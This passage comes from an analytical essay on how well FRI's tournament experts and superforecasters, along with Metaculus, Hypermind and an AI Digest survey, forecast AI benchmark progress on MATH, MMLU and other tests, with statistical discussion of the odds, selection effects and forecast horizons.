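| Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The benchmark results are the records at the end of 2024, the most likely deadline for the forecasts. If the MATH and MMLU questions closed in June 2024 instead, the errors would be smaller by about four points on MATH and two on MMLU.

The probabilities come directly from FRI, but the medians are less certain. The experts' median for MATH comes from Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. The superforecasters' median must have been lower, because their 95th percentile was below the experts' 95% and more than 15 points above their own median. The MMLU limits come from similar reasoning. The QuALITY medians are estimates that assume bell-shaped forecasts of equal width.

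FRI's averages of 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts are correct, since the four probabilities add up to 38.9% and 98.5%. The Olympiad question could resolve this early only if AI beat most of the forecasts, so it should arguably be left out. Leaving it out raises the averages to 12.2% and 30.0%, but the experts' average is still about 2.5 times the superforecasters'. Both groups are well below the average of about 50% expected from a well-calibrated group.

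### Why the odds are not 65 to 1

If the four questions were independent tests, the experts would have given the whole set of results a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. The ratio between these chances is about 65, the product of the ratios in the last row. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the better view of AI would then be more than 98% sure that it was the experts.

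This overstates the evidence, partly because FRI's measure uses tail probabilities, which include every result above the actual one. The experts' 25% on MMLU includes the chance they gave to scores of 95% or 98%, and they shouldn't get credit for scores that didn't happen. A fairer ratio compares the probability each group put on the score that AI systems reached. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of the same width, that ratio would be 2.3 on MMLU instead of 3.5, and the product for all four questions would fall from 65 to about 16.

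The larger problem is that the four questions were not independent, because the same few laboratories, and often the same models, produced the results. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023 and also answered the questions in the system that led on QuALITY. OpenAI's o1 held both the MATH and MMLU records at the end of 2024, and the Olympiad systems came from the same work on models that reason at length. Forecasters would have done well or badly on all four questions depending on whether they expected a surge in language models.

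Suppose, as an extreme case, that both groups believed AI progress would either surge or stall, and that each of the four results would be almost certain in a surge and almost impossible in a stall. The experts put the chance of a surge at 25% and the superforecasters at 10%. When the first result comes in, it favours the experts by 2.5 to 1. The other three add almost no evidence, because both groups expect them once they know there has been a surge.

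The questions were not linked that tightly. The QuALITY result depended on whether anyone submitted a model, and Olympiad gold required progress in writing proofs, which the benchmarks did not test. The true odds are therefore between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1, probably much closer to 3 to 1. At 3 to 1, someone who started with no opinion would be 75% sure that the experts had the better view.

### How few AI specialists answered

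FRI's summary does not give the number of forecasters on each of the four questions. Hadshar gives figures for two other AI questions. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters but only five AI specialists forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given date that artificial general intelligence exists. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters and nine AI specialists forecast the date of the first advanced AI.

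Dropout does not fully explain the low numbers. After the tournament, 23 AI specialists filled in a survey about AI timelines, so most of those still taking part had skipped both questions. Those who chose to answer may have been unusual, as they apparently were in one case in Hadshar's figures. The tournament asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, which would probably require extremely capable AI. Five of the AI specialists surveyed had answered that question during the tournament, and their median was 25%. When all 23 answered it in the survey, the median was 5%. The superforecasters' median barely changed (2.75% from 34 people in the tournament and 3% from 78 in the survey).

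The survey paid nothing for accuracy, so some respondents may have thought less carefully. It also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, mostly after ChatGPT's release, which if anything should have raised the specialists' estimates. The drop from 25% to 5% suggests that the specialists who volunteered for a question about dramatic change were those who took the possibility most seriously. If the same happened on the benchmark questions, FRI's "domain experts" expected faster AI progress than the tournament's AI specialists as a whole.

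Even without such selection, nine people is a very small sample. If they were drawn at random from a larger population of AI specialists, a 96% confidence interval for that population's median would run from the second-lowest of the nine forecasts to the second-highest. With 30 people, a similar interval would run only from about the tenth-lowest forecast to the twenty-first.

The forecasts of the 30 or so superforecasters were not independent. Hadshar reports that the spread of their median estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% over the course of the tournament, while the spread among the domain experts grew by 35%. Such convergence can come from sharing good arguments or from deferring to one another. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suspected deference. In a comment on Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023), he wrote that superforecasters had struck him as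 much more prone to groupthink than he expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a significance test for all the resolved questions together, but none for the AI questions alone. A simple test on the four AI questions would be inconclusive. If each group were equally likely to come out ahead on any question, the experts would come out ahead on all four one time in 16, and one group or the other would do so one time in eight. Both probabilities are above the usual significance threshold of one in 20, even with the generous assumption that the questions were independent. This test is weak because it ignores the size of the gaps, but stronger tests need the individual forecasts.

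### Why the groups were level over all 38 questions

The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the tournament's most and least accurate groups is compatible with the AI results, because AI questions made up only 4 of the 38 items. If every item counted equally and the groups tied on the other 34, even a very large expert lead of one standard deviation on the AI questions would give the experts an overall lead of only about 0.1. An overall gap of 0.18 would require a lead of about 1.7 on the AI questions.

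The groups had little chance to differ on many of the other questions. Some asked whether an unlikely event would happen, such as one involving nuclear or biological weapons, and forecasters who all gave it a low probability got nearly identical scores when it didn't. Others concerned quantities that change slowly, so anyone who looked up the latest figure would be roughly right. When FRI published the first results in 2023, Astral Codex Ten noted that superforecasters and experts used clear past data where it existed and ended up with similar forecasts, and that they disagreed mainly about things that had never happened before.

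On climate technology the groups did disagree, and the superforecasters were closer. FRI compared their forecasts for 2024 with two results.

| | Result | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.01 million tonnes a year | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

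Both groups expected far too much progress on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts' hydrogen forecast was off by a dollar more than the superforecasters', and their carbon capture forecast was 60 times the actual amount, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters. Larger errors like these would have offset some of the experts' lead on AI when FRI averaged over all the questions.

The overall comparison also provides little evidence about AI specialists in particular, because FRI scored experts on questions within their own fields. The expert group therefore combines AI specialists on AI, nuclear specialists on nuclear weapons and so on. This mixed group scored about the same as the superforecasters, but one kind of expert could have beaten them while another lost to them.

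### Better knowledge or greater optimism

One explanation for the experts' lead on AI is that they understood the subject better. In 2023, Steinhardt compared the tournament's MATH and MMLU forecasts with what was known by then and ranked its AI experts above its superforecasters. He had previously thought that experts underestimated AI even more than forecasters did, and in 2021 he had himself expected slower progress on MATH than the forecasters he commissioned. He attributed the experts' improvement partly to effort, since he had heard the earlier opinions in hallway conversations, while the tournament's experts had to write down numbers with some money at stake. He also suspected selection, because experts who bother to register forecasts may be the most likely to be right.

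The early MATH forecasts support the knowledge explanation, because the superforecasters' first-stage forecasts were far too low given the result of Google's Minerva model, while the AI experts' were not. Steinhardt thought the experts might simply have heard of the result in time. Following the literature gives a modest advantage that any diligent forecaster could copy. The superforecasters later took Minerva into account but were less willing to change their general view of AI. Peter McCluskey recalled that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

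Some experts may also have had nonpublic information. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the tournament's subject specialists typically worked in academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks. One participant sat out the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result early, and others may have had similar knowledge. There is no evidence that anyone used inside information, but it would have helped most on MMLU, where the experts' lead was also largest.

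The other explanation is that both groups made the same mistake, but the experts erred less because they were more optimistic about technology in general. The climate results fit this well. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on hydrogen, carbon capture and AI, and were closer only where progress turned out to be fast. The climate specialists were different people from the AI specialists, but people who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. The AI specialists had a further reason to expect fast progress, because FRI had recruited many of its experts through organisations concerned about existential risk.

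The size of the experts' lead was also fairly even across the four questions. Assuming bell-shaped forecasts, the MATH result was 0.8 standard deviations above the experts' median and 1.3 above the superforecasters', a difference of 0.5. The corresponding differences were 0.8 on MMLU, 0.7 on QuALITY and 0.6 on the Olympiad. The experts' forecasts look much like the superforecasters' shifted towards faster progress. Detailed knowledge would more likely have helped a lot on some questions and hardly at all on others. However, a correct general belief, such as that larger models would keep improving, would also produce an even lead, and holding it for good reasons is a kind of understanding. Because progress was faster than forecast on all four questions, the results cannot distinguish that understanding from optimism. An AI question on which progress had been slower than forecast would have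 been a much better test.

Most commentary has stressed the mistake both groups made. Dylan Matthews's 2025 Vox article on the results was headlined "A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress ..." Matthews presented the tournament as a promising way to adjudicate between well-informed people who disagree about AI's pace, such as François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Chollet had recently come to expect advanced AI sooner, while Patel had become more pessimistic. The tournament is only of limited help in choosing between them, because it compared groups, and the experts' lead could come from either knowledge or optimism.

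The headline is accurate about the direction of the errors but understates the difference between the groups. A more technical review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), does something similar. It cites Steinhardt for the claim that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated benchmarks such as MATH, with the results in the far right tail of their forecasts. Steinhardt used the phrase "far right tail" about the forecasters he had commissioned in 2021. In 2023 he judged that AI experts had done "pretty well", and better than generalist forecasters. That judgment was provisional because the 2024 results were not in, and the 15-point error on MATH makes it look a little generous.

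The tournament's question about the most that anyone would spend on a single AI training run supports both explanations. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts of all kinds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. By his figure, OpenAI had already spent more by August 2022 than either group forecast for 2024, and the experts were again closer. For 2030, both groups expected a maximum of only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Ajeya Cotra.

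The experts' initial forecasts were much higher. A commenter under Cotra's post, who had looked up the question in FRI's full report on the tournament, pointed out that the experts lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. The teams' recorded arguments for low figures included that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of data would keep models small. Most of these arguments sounded reasonable in 2022, but the months of discussion left the experts' forecasts less accurate than they had been at the start.

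FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk forecasts, so the experts' better record on AI doesn't make their higher estimates of extinction risk more credible.

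## How simple rules and other forecasters did on questions of this kind

How bad a 15-point error on MATH was depends on how well anyone could have done. A participant could have copied the latest score, extended the recent trend, or looked up what people outside the tournament expected. FRI compared the participants with the first two methods, but reported the results only for all 38 resolved items together.

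The no-change forecast assumes the latest known value will persist, and trend extrapolation assumes the recent rate of change will continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

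FRI attributes the success of these rules partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. If experts thought an attack was unlikely and it did not happen by 2024, a forecast of 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a reasonable forecast of 2% gets 0.0004. The 0% forecast keeps its perfect score until an attack happens, and two years is too short to show why ignoring the risk is a mistake. On carbon capture, both groups expected rapid growth that did not come, so a forecast of little change would almost certainly have been more accurate.

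Taking a median helps when people's errors point in different directions and partly cancel. On the AI benchmarks, most participants made the same error, so combining their forecasts could not remove it.

The no-change forecast is also hard to beat on records, because most of the time they don't change. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) used it as the baseline for predicting world records in speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible) over periods such as a month. They beat it with a statistical model in which improvements follow a power law, and the same approach beat it on machine-learning benchmarks. No change is usually the right forecast over a month, but the tournament's participants were forecasting more than two years ahead, in a field where a single paper had just raised one of the records by 43 points.

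### The two rules applied to MATH and MMLU

FRI's summary does not show how the rules did on the AI questions alone, but anyone can apply them to the scores that were public in October 2022. The calculations below do this with simple arithmetic and are not FRI's results. They assume that the questions closed at the end of 2024.

The no-change forecast did badly. For MATH it gives 50.3%, which was 44.5 points too low, an error about three times that of the experts' median. For MMLU it gives 67.5%, or 75.2% for someone who had heard of Google's Flan-PaLM, which were 25 and 17 points too low. It was easy to beat on these questions, though, because a record cannot fall and any forecaster who expected some progress was bound to do better.

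Trend extrapolation did much better, partly because scores can't exceed 100%. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt extrapolated the record score on MATH in July 2022. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. He put the increase at roughly 2.9 points a month, which gave 85.1% for June 2023. (He seems to have counted 15 months, but the interval was closer to 16, which makes it 2.7 points a month.) Extended to the end of 2024, the trend reaches about 133%. Capped at 100%, the forecast is about five points above the actual 94.8%.

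An S-shaped curve avoids predicting scores above 100%. The usual one, the logistic curve, assumes that the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) grow by the same factor in equal periods. On MATH the odds rose from 0.074 to 1.01 in 16 months, almost 14-fold. The end of 2024 was another 30 months away, about 1.9 times as long, so at the same rate the odds would grow about 143-fold, to roughly 145. That corresponds to a score of 99.3%.

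Both methods need a starting score and a latest score, and forecasters could reasonably have chosen different ones.

| Scores used | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Record at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: 6.9% (March 2021) to 50.3% (Minerva with voting, June 2022) | 133%, so 100% | 99% | 94.8% |
| MATH: 6.9% to 33.6% (Minerva with one attempt) | 84% | 95% | 94.8% |
| MMLU: 43.9% (GPT-3, July 2020) to 67.5% (Chinchilla, March 2022) | 106%, so 100% | 91% | 92.3% |
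| MMLU: 43.9% to 75.2% (Flan-PaLM, October 2022) | 106%, so 100% | 92% | 92.3% |
| MMLU: 53.9% (GPT-3 with further training, July 2020) to 67.5% | 90% | 84% | 92.3% |
| MMLU: 53.9% to 75.2% | 96% | 89% | 92.3% |

Minerva's single-attempt score is arguably the fairer comparison with the models of 2021, which were not scored by a vote over 64 attempts. Using it lowers the straight-line forecast for MATH by 16 points, even with the original forecast capped at 100%. On MMLU, the choice between two versions of GPT-3 changes the forecasts by up to ten points. The date of the forecast matters even more. The MATH record had not changed for over a year before Minerva, so any of the methods would have forecast about 7% for the end of 2024 if applied a week before Google's announcement.

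The S-shaped curve was within five points of the result in five of the six cases, which looks impressive beside the experts' 15-point error on MATH. It did worse for June 2023. On MATH, the curve through Minerva's 50.3% gives 88% for that date and the straight line gives 83%, but the record was 69.6%. Both looked good 18 months later mainly because the record was approaching 100%, so they could not be too high by much. On MMLU, the curve through Chinchilla's score was too low for June 2023, giving 81% when the record was 86.4%.

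It is also easy to pick a good curve after seeing the results, so Steinhardt's reasoning, which he published in advance, is better evidence. He noted that benchmark scores often rise quickly at first and more slowly later, and guessed that MATH would improve at 60% of its previous speed. This gave 71% for June 2023, within two points of the record. The tournament's experts seem to have expected a much sharper slowdown. Their median of 80% for 2024 implies a rise of about one point a month, roughly a third of the previous speed, and the superforecasters' lower median implies an even slower rise. If either group had assumed only Steinhardt's slowdown, its forecast for the end of 2024 would have been close to 100%.

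A trend estimated from two scores is unreliable, but most benchmarks do not last long enough to provide many more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to address this with a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if nobody ran them on the same test. A forecaster can then extend a trend that continues after any single benchmark has saturated. Participants in 2022 had no such method, and even with one they would have had to convert the trend back into a score on MATH or MMLU.

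### What Metaculus and Hypermind expected

The most useful comparison is with people who forecast the same records at about the same time. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset on the following* (2022) opened on 4 July 2022, a few days after Minerva was announced, and had 60 forecasters when it closed in June 2025. Steinhardt recorded its early medians that July, along with those for a matching question on MMLU. The 2023 MMLU figure comes from a reader's comment on his post, but it is consistent with his remark that his own median of 82% was close to the community's.

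| | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Metaculus median in July 2022 | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| MATH, record | 69.6% | 91.1% | About 98% (500 problems) |
| MMLU, Metaculus median in July 2022 | About 83% | 88% | 93% |
| MMLU, record | 86.4% | About 90% | At least 92.3% |

Metaculus users overestimated MATH scores in the first year and underestimated them after that. Their MMLU forecasts were always within about four points. The midpoints between their June 2024 and June 2025 medians, 85.5% for MATH and 90.5% for MMLU, can serve as rough forecasts for the end of 2024. On that basis, they were nine points too low on MATH, compared with 15 for the tournament's experts, and two points too low on MMLU.

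They did this with less information, because the tournament's participants could revise their forecasts for another three and a half months. Steinhardt's post was public throughout, so any participant who found it could have copied the Metaculus figures. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* quotes one participant who cited an earlier post of his, about how badly forecasters had underestimated MATH, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Both groups' final medians for 2024 were still below the Metaculus medians, or at best close to them on MMLU.

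Hypermind's forecasters had also seen their earlier forecasts prove too low. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra recounts, they expected a MATH record of about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The record was 50.3%. They had forecast only 52% for 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly high. In August 2022 they raised their MATH median for June 2023 to 64.1%, about five points below the result. But their MMLU median of 72.5% was 14 points too low, and below the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought existing methods could already reach.

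A participant in both contests suggested several reasons. Hypermind's traders seemed less well informed, and the interface, as this person remembered it, limited how wide a forecast could be. It also displayed the current record, which probably drew uninformed forecasters' estimates down towards it. If so, some of Hypermind's error on MMLU came from people unintentionally making something close to a no-change forecast.

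Steinhardt did about as well as Metaculus. His medians for June 2023 were 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU, and the results fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles. His forecast included a 12% chance of no significant progress. To estimate this, he counted six record-setting language-model papers since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year, and calculated an 18% chance that none would appear in the following year. He put the chance that no papers aimed specifically at mathematics would appear at 33%. He then allowed for the likelihood that both kinds of paper would stop appearing together, and for the possibility that a new model might not be tested on MATH.

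*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated in this comparison and the Hypermind forecasters as the group that underestimated progress most. The ranking is fair overall, but it rests on two benchmarks, and the same models influenced the results on both. Steinhardt thought Hypermind's forecast for MATH in 2023 was better than his own, because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

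### A survey with a one-year horizon

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after OpenAI announced o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
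| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real faults in software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | Unchanged | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | Unchanged | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

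The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. It beat a forecast of no change on all five, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified if no change means staying at o3's 71.7%. Participants could also give an interval they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These intervals were about right, since 70% to 87% of them contained it, depending on the benchmark. Only about a third of participants gave usable intervals, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

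Some of the results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench figure covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. OpenAI's own tests gave o3 a score of 24% on FrontierMath, while Epoch's gave it at most 18.7%. A forecaster who trusted the lower figure might have predicted a lower result for the end of the year.

These forecasts look better than the tournament's in large part because they had a shorter horizon. A year leaves time for fewer new models, and the participants had already seen reasoning models, which drove much of the year's progress. The tournament's forecasters had to look ahead 26 months from October 2022, a period in which ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1 were released. If forecasting errors come from unrelated surprises that are as likely to be good as bad, they grow with the square root of time, and a 26-month forecast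 should miss by about 1.5 times as much as a 12-month one. If forecasters consistently misjudge the speed of progress, errors grow in proportion to time, and the 26-month forecast should miss by about 2.2 times as much. Adjusting for the horizon in these two ways reduces the experts' 15-point error on MATH to between 7 and 10 points over a year. That is similar to the survey's error on SWE-bench Verified and much smaller than its error on Cybench.

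The Metaculus forecasts for MATH show the effect more directly, because the same people made them at the same time. The forecasts were off by about 4, 8 and 10 points at horizons of one, two and three years. In August 2023, Metaculus users also forecast the June 2024 records, less than a year ahead. Their median for MATH was 88.9%, about two points too low, and their median for MMLU was 90.2%, almost exactly right.

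Even within a year, one announcement can change forecasts a lot. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among participants who answered before o3 was announced, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The earlier forecasts resemble the superforecasters' first MATH forecasts, which they made without taking Minerva into account. The tournament's participants had time to correct that mistake, but GPT-4 came out after their forecasts were final.

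Reasoning from trends also misled some participants. Some who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve, which pointed to about 90%. Progress stopped at 81%, and Epoch's reviewer could not fully explain why. On Cybench, some forecasters relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

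The survey's participants were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This could explain why, unlike the tournament's participants, they did not underestimate progress. But those who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others and scored slightly worse, a difference that was not statistically significant.

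They were much less accurate about revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. This was again partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. It gave the latest total as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI that was several months old, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the updated figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, so extending the earlier trend would also have produced too low a forecast.

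Forecasters sometimes expect too much from AI. *2025 in AI predictions* checked a collection of public predictions about that year and found that most had overestimated progress. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, but the best score was 37.2%. According to the post, people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. The tournament did not select its superforecasters for making such predictions, and it asked everyone for a full range of outcomes instead of a single bold claim.

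FRI's later panel of experts seems to have underestimated AI progress, as the tournament's forecasters did. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, and a system has reportedly reached 33%. The forecast would be at least 19 points too low if both figures refer to the same set of problems, which has not been confirmed.
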